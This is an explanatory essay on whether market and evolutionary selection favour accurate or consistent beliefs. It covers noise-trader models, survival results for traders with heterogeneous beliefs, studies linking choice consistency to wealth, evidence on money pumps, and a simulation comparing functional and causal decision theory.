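*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) presents a model in which people with false beliefs can earn more than people with correct ones. Investors divide their money between a bond and a share when they are young, and sell everything when they are old. Both assets pay the same fixed dividend. The bond always costs $1, but the number of shares is fixed, so a share is worth whatever the next generation will pay for it. Sophisticated investors estimate this price correctly, while "noise traders" misjudge it by an amount that varies randomly from one generation to the next.

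If everyone were sophisticated, the share would also cost $1. But a sophisticated investor knows that the next generation's noise traders may be gloomy when she has to sell, so she buys shares only at a discount. The discount benefits whoever holds the shares, and optimistic noise traders hold more of them. On average, a noise trader earns more than a sophisticated investor by

ρ − (1 + r)²(ρ² + σ²) / (2γμσ²)

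Here ρ is the noise traders' average overestimate of the next price, σ is the standard deviation of their overestimates, μ is their share of the population, r is the dividend and γ measures everyone's risk aversion.

Suppose half the investors are noise traders, ρ and σ are both 10 cents, the dividend is $1 a generation and γ is 100. The share then costs 92.5 cents on average and earns 7.5 cents more than the same money in bonds. The average noise trader holds 1.4 shares and the average sophisticated investor 0.6, so the noise trader's extra shares earn him 6 cents. He loses 4 cents of this because he buys most when other noise traders are pushing up the price, which leaves him 2 cents ahead of the sophisticated investor.

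But he has also taken more risk than he would have wanted if his beliefs had been correct. Although his average wealth is higher than a sophisticated investor's, his expected utility is lower. Given his own attitude to risk, he would need another 8 cents to be as well off as the sophisticated investor.

Even noise traders' advantage in average wealth may be misleading. De Long and colleagues warn that these traders' returns vary so much that nearly all might end up poor while a few became very rich, as happens with gamblers who stake everything on each bet.

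Whether noise traders spread depends on what newcomers imitate. With the numbers above, noise traders earn more than sophisticated investors only if they make up over 40 per cent of all investors. If there are fewer of them, prices are steadier and sophisticated investors bet more heavily against them. So if newcomers copy whichever strategy has recently earned more, noise traders tend to take over if they start above 40 per cent and dwindle if they start below it. If newcomers copy the strategy that gave people more utility, noise traders dwindle wherever they start. De Long and colleagues find the first kind of imitation plausible because investors may think high returns show skill when they are a reward for taking risks.

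*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang 2026) shows that rational and boundedly rational traders can also coexist indefinitely if each kind does better when the other is common. Rational traders profit from others' mistakes, and their trades correct prices, which makes trading less costly for everyone else. Zhang assumes these benefits rather than deriving them from a model of how people trade.

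### When accurate beliefs win

Suppose Rosa and Tom bet on the weather in every round, and the chance of rain is always 60 per cent. Rosa's credence in rain is 0.6 and Tom's is 0.5. Both have logarithmic utility, as followers of the Kelly rule do, so the share of invested money that each spends on rain tickets equals their credence in rain. The ratio of Rosa's wealth to Tom's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when it rains and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it stays dry. If they start with equal wealth and it rains in 60 of the first 100 rounds, Rosa is about 7.5 times as rich as Tom. After 300 rounds with the same proportion of rain, she is about 420 times as rich.

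The price of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is the average of the traders' credences, weighted by wealth. It starts at 55 cents and approaches 60 as Rosa gets richer. Blume and Easley point out that the traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a good reasoner's confidence in two rival hypotheses would.

Tom's credences are perfectly consistent. He loses because they are inaccurate, so his losses do nothing to show that markets punish inconsistency.

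Rosa's success also depends on how much each of them spends. In this kind of market, a trader's fortunes depend on a survival index:

log β − Σ p × log(p/q)

Here β measures her patience, p is the true probability of each state and q is her credence in it. Anyone whose index is lower than someone else's eventually has almost nothing. If Rosa spends 5 per cent of her wealth each round and Tom spends 2 per cent, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Tom ends up with nearly everything, and the ticket moves towards the wrong price, 50 cents. But Rosa hasn't done badly by her own standards, because she preferred to spend her money early.

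In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley prove that if people can trade claims on anything that might happen (complete markets), only patience and beliefs determine who survives, in the sense of still having something to consume in the distant future. Their result also assumes that the economy neither grows without limit nor shrinks to nothing, and that people maximise expected utility added up over time. Among equally patient people, those with more accurate beliefs survive.

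When markets are incomplete, people with mistaken expectations can end up richer than people with accurate ones. Suppose farmers can save but can't bet on the harvest. One who wrongly expects terrible harvests will save more than her neighbours and may become the richest of them, because they can't profit from her mistake by betting against her. But she will have gone without things she would have bought if she had known the true odds. Rieger also finds that traders with mistaken expectations survive when people can borrow only against collateral.

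Mistaken traders can survive even in complete markets, depending on preferences. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains that some economists treat a person's dislike of risk and her willingness to postpone spending as separate traits. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, shows that when these traits are separate, traders with less accurate beliefs can survive, or even dominate, under a wide range of plausible assumptions.

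Selection may also take a long time. In a simulation from *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a learner who quickly settled on nearly correct beliefs gained at first against one who eventually learned the truth, and lost only later. According to *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), successful bold bets can make some people extremely rich for a while. Many of today's richest traders may therefore have been mainly lucky.

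Even when a market rewards accuracy, the people in it may be worse off for having traded. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) describe two people with logarithmic utility who disagree about which of two states will occur. Each gives a different state a credence of 0.6. If they can bet, each arranges to consume 0.6 units in the state they consider likelier and 0.4 in the other. Each prefers this to a certain 0.5, but only because they expect to win at the other's expense. If the true probability of each state is between about 0.45 and 0.55, both would get more expected utility from the certain 0.5.

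### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested directly whether consistent people are richer. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue account and a red one, knowing that either was equally likely to pay out. The computer kept changing how many tokens of one colour they had to give up for one of the other. A person's choices might include these two:

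| | Most she could put in blue alone | Most she could put in red alone | What she chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 100 | 50 | 20 blue, 40 red |
| Another round | 50 | 100 | 40 blue, 20 red |

In the first of these rounds she could have had 50 blue and 25 red tokens, more of both colours than she chose in the second. In the second she could have had 25 blue and 50 red, more of both than she chose in the first. No ranking that treats more tokens as better can explain both choices. A common measure of consistency is how far we would have to shrink her options to remove the contradiction. Here the answer is to 80 per cent of their size, so she scores 0.8, where a perfectly consistent person scores 1.

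*Who is rational?* (2011), a summary of the study by Choi and colleagues, reports that the sample was 1,182 Dutch households and that people with more income and education chose more consistently. Choi and colleagues found that a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This estimate controlled for income, education and family structure, and it changed little when they added past income, risk tolerance and personality test results.

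This difference is substantial, but it doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer. Paying close attention may help people both choose more consistently in an experiment and manage their savings better, and so may education. In 2018 Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues reported that a randomised programme supporting girls' schooling in Malawi led the girls to choose more consistently four years later. This is evidence that supporting education can improve consistency, but it doesn't show whether consistency affects wealth.

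The score also measures only how closely a person's choices fit some ranking of the options, not whether the choices are good. Someone who always puts everything in the red account is perfectly consistent, even when blue would give her twice as many tokens at the same odds. A high score doesn't mean that she maximises expected utility, either. And with just two accounts, we can't tell from a low score whether she has circular preferences or can't rank some of the options.

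### Looking for people who have lost money

Gigerenzer judges rules of thumb by how well they work where people use them. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that inconsistency leaves people worse off. They found 107 articles on money pumps or Dutch books and circular preferences, but none described a real person being repeatedly exploited in this way.

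There is more evidence on a related inconsistency, known as preference reversal. Suppose a woman prefers bet A, which will probably win her a small sum, to bet B, which might win her a large one, but when asked to price them, she values A at $3 and B at $5. An experimenter can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. A review of 1,036 articles on such reversals found only four that tested whether people lost money through them. In all four, once experimenters began to exploit the reversals, either the reversals became much rarer or the losses became much smaller. In one group, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

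Arkes and colleagues also wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers, asking for cases in which inconsistency had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved closer examination. They mention an experiment with more than 800 participants in which people who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more than the others. In another study, 125 academics, most of them economists, gave their beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their beliefs was not correlated with their accuracy. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) add that men's beliefs about the test's pros and cons didn't explain whether they said they had taken it, so the study offers no evidence that inconsistent beliefs left anyone worse off.

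Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of evidence that inconsistency harms people doesn't show it is harmless. Few researchers have looked, and exploiting someone requires knowing her preferences and getting her to keep trading. Besides, a money-pump argument needs only one foreseeable loss, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone loses money repeatedly.

The experiments with reversals support both sides. People lost money through inconsistent choices and then stopped making them, which suggests that they came to see those choices as mistakes. But they learned so quickly that inconsistency may cost most people very little. The Dutch result is compatible with such small losses, because careful people could be richer for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

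### Preferences that other people can see

Selection can also act on what people want. Economists have modelled this since 1992, when Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed the approach. In these models, people choose rationally given their preferences, but preferences that bring more money or offspring become more common.

Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide and offers a recipient either $1 or $4. If the recipient refuses, both get nothing. Most recipients accept either offer, but a few resent a $1 offer so much that they would rather get nothing. If proposers can recognise a resentful recipient with probability q, they offer her $4 when they do and $1 when they don't. She refuses the $1, so she averages 4q dollars, while everyone else gets $1. Resentment therefore spreads if q is above 1/4. Once more than a third of recipients are resentful, proposers also offer $4 to anyone whose type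 they can't tell, because a $1 offer is too likely to be refused.

If nobody can see who is resentful, the few resentful people refuse every offer and earn nothing. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, evolution generally favours the behaviour expected of people who care only about material gain. For resentment to survive, its signal must also be hard to fake, because someone who looks resentful but accepts everything gets the large offers and never loses a small one.

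The resentful person chooses rationally when she refuses $1, because she would rather have nothing than accept an insult. Her success shows that people can benefit from wanting something other than money, as a hitchhiker who hates breaking promises does, but not that they can benefit from choosing badly given what they want.

### A simulated contest between decision theories

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had decision theories compete in a simulation. The 10,000 agents met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents followed functional decision theory (FDT), a third followed causal decision theory (CDT) and always defected, and a third always cooperated. Before choosing, each agent saw a signal of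 the other's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, the average payoffs were:

| Opponent | FDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | 3.85 | 4 |
| Always cooperates | 9.85 | 10 |
| FDT agent | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| All opponents | 6.8 | 6.1 |

Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and FDT agents took over the population. Their whole advantage came from meeting one another. When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, it was too unreliable for them to cooperate, and they did no better than CDT agents.

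Topper built several conditions into the contest that help FDT agents. Agents can read each other's types, and FDT agents who receive the same signal always make the same choice. There are no followers of evidential decision theory (EDT), who might also cooperate with near copies of themselves. There are also no mimics, which would send the same signals as FDT agents but always defect. A mimic would average 9.4 against FDT agents, compared with the 6.7 they get from each other, so mimics would spread, at least until FDT agents stopped trusting the signal.

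Topper also ran Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, using prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99 per cent of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT agents took over again. But defenders of CDT already accept that CDT agents earn less on average here, and still think it rational to take both boxes. Reproducing agents in proportion to their earnings can't settle whether they are right, because it favours whatever disposition the predictor rewards.

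In a third game, agents tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, and FDT again did better. But Topper had CDT agents ignore one another when estimating the average. CDT doesn't require this, since an agent can predict what others like her will guess without believing that she influences them. Topper admits that this treatment of CDT agents is rather shallow.

### What earnings are evidence of

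Earnings best reflect the quality of people's choices when they want money, face the same circumstances and could have chosen differently. Rosa and Tom nearly meet these conditions when they are equally patient. They want the same thing and bet on the same weather, and Tom could have changed his bets. As he keeps losing, he has good reason to suspect that his credence in rain is too low. But he could learn the same thing without betting, by counting the rainy rounds.

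If we judged people by earnings alone, we would also praise the noise trader who takes risks he would regret if he understood them, and criticise Rosa for spending her money when she wanted to. Both errors come from treating wealth as what people want. We can avoid them by asking how well each person's choices serve their own aims, given the true probabilities.

Such a correction does not settle the dispute between FDT and CDT. Topper's agents all want the same payoffs, but others treat them differently because of how they are disposed to choose. One-boxers and two-boxers already disagree about whether that makes the comparison unfair.
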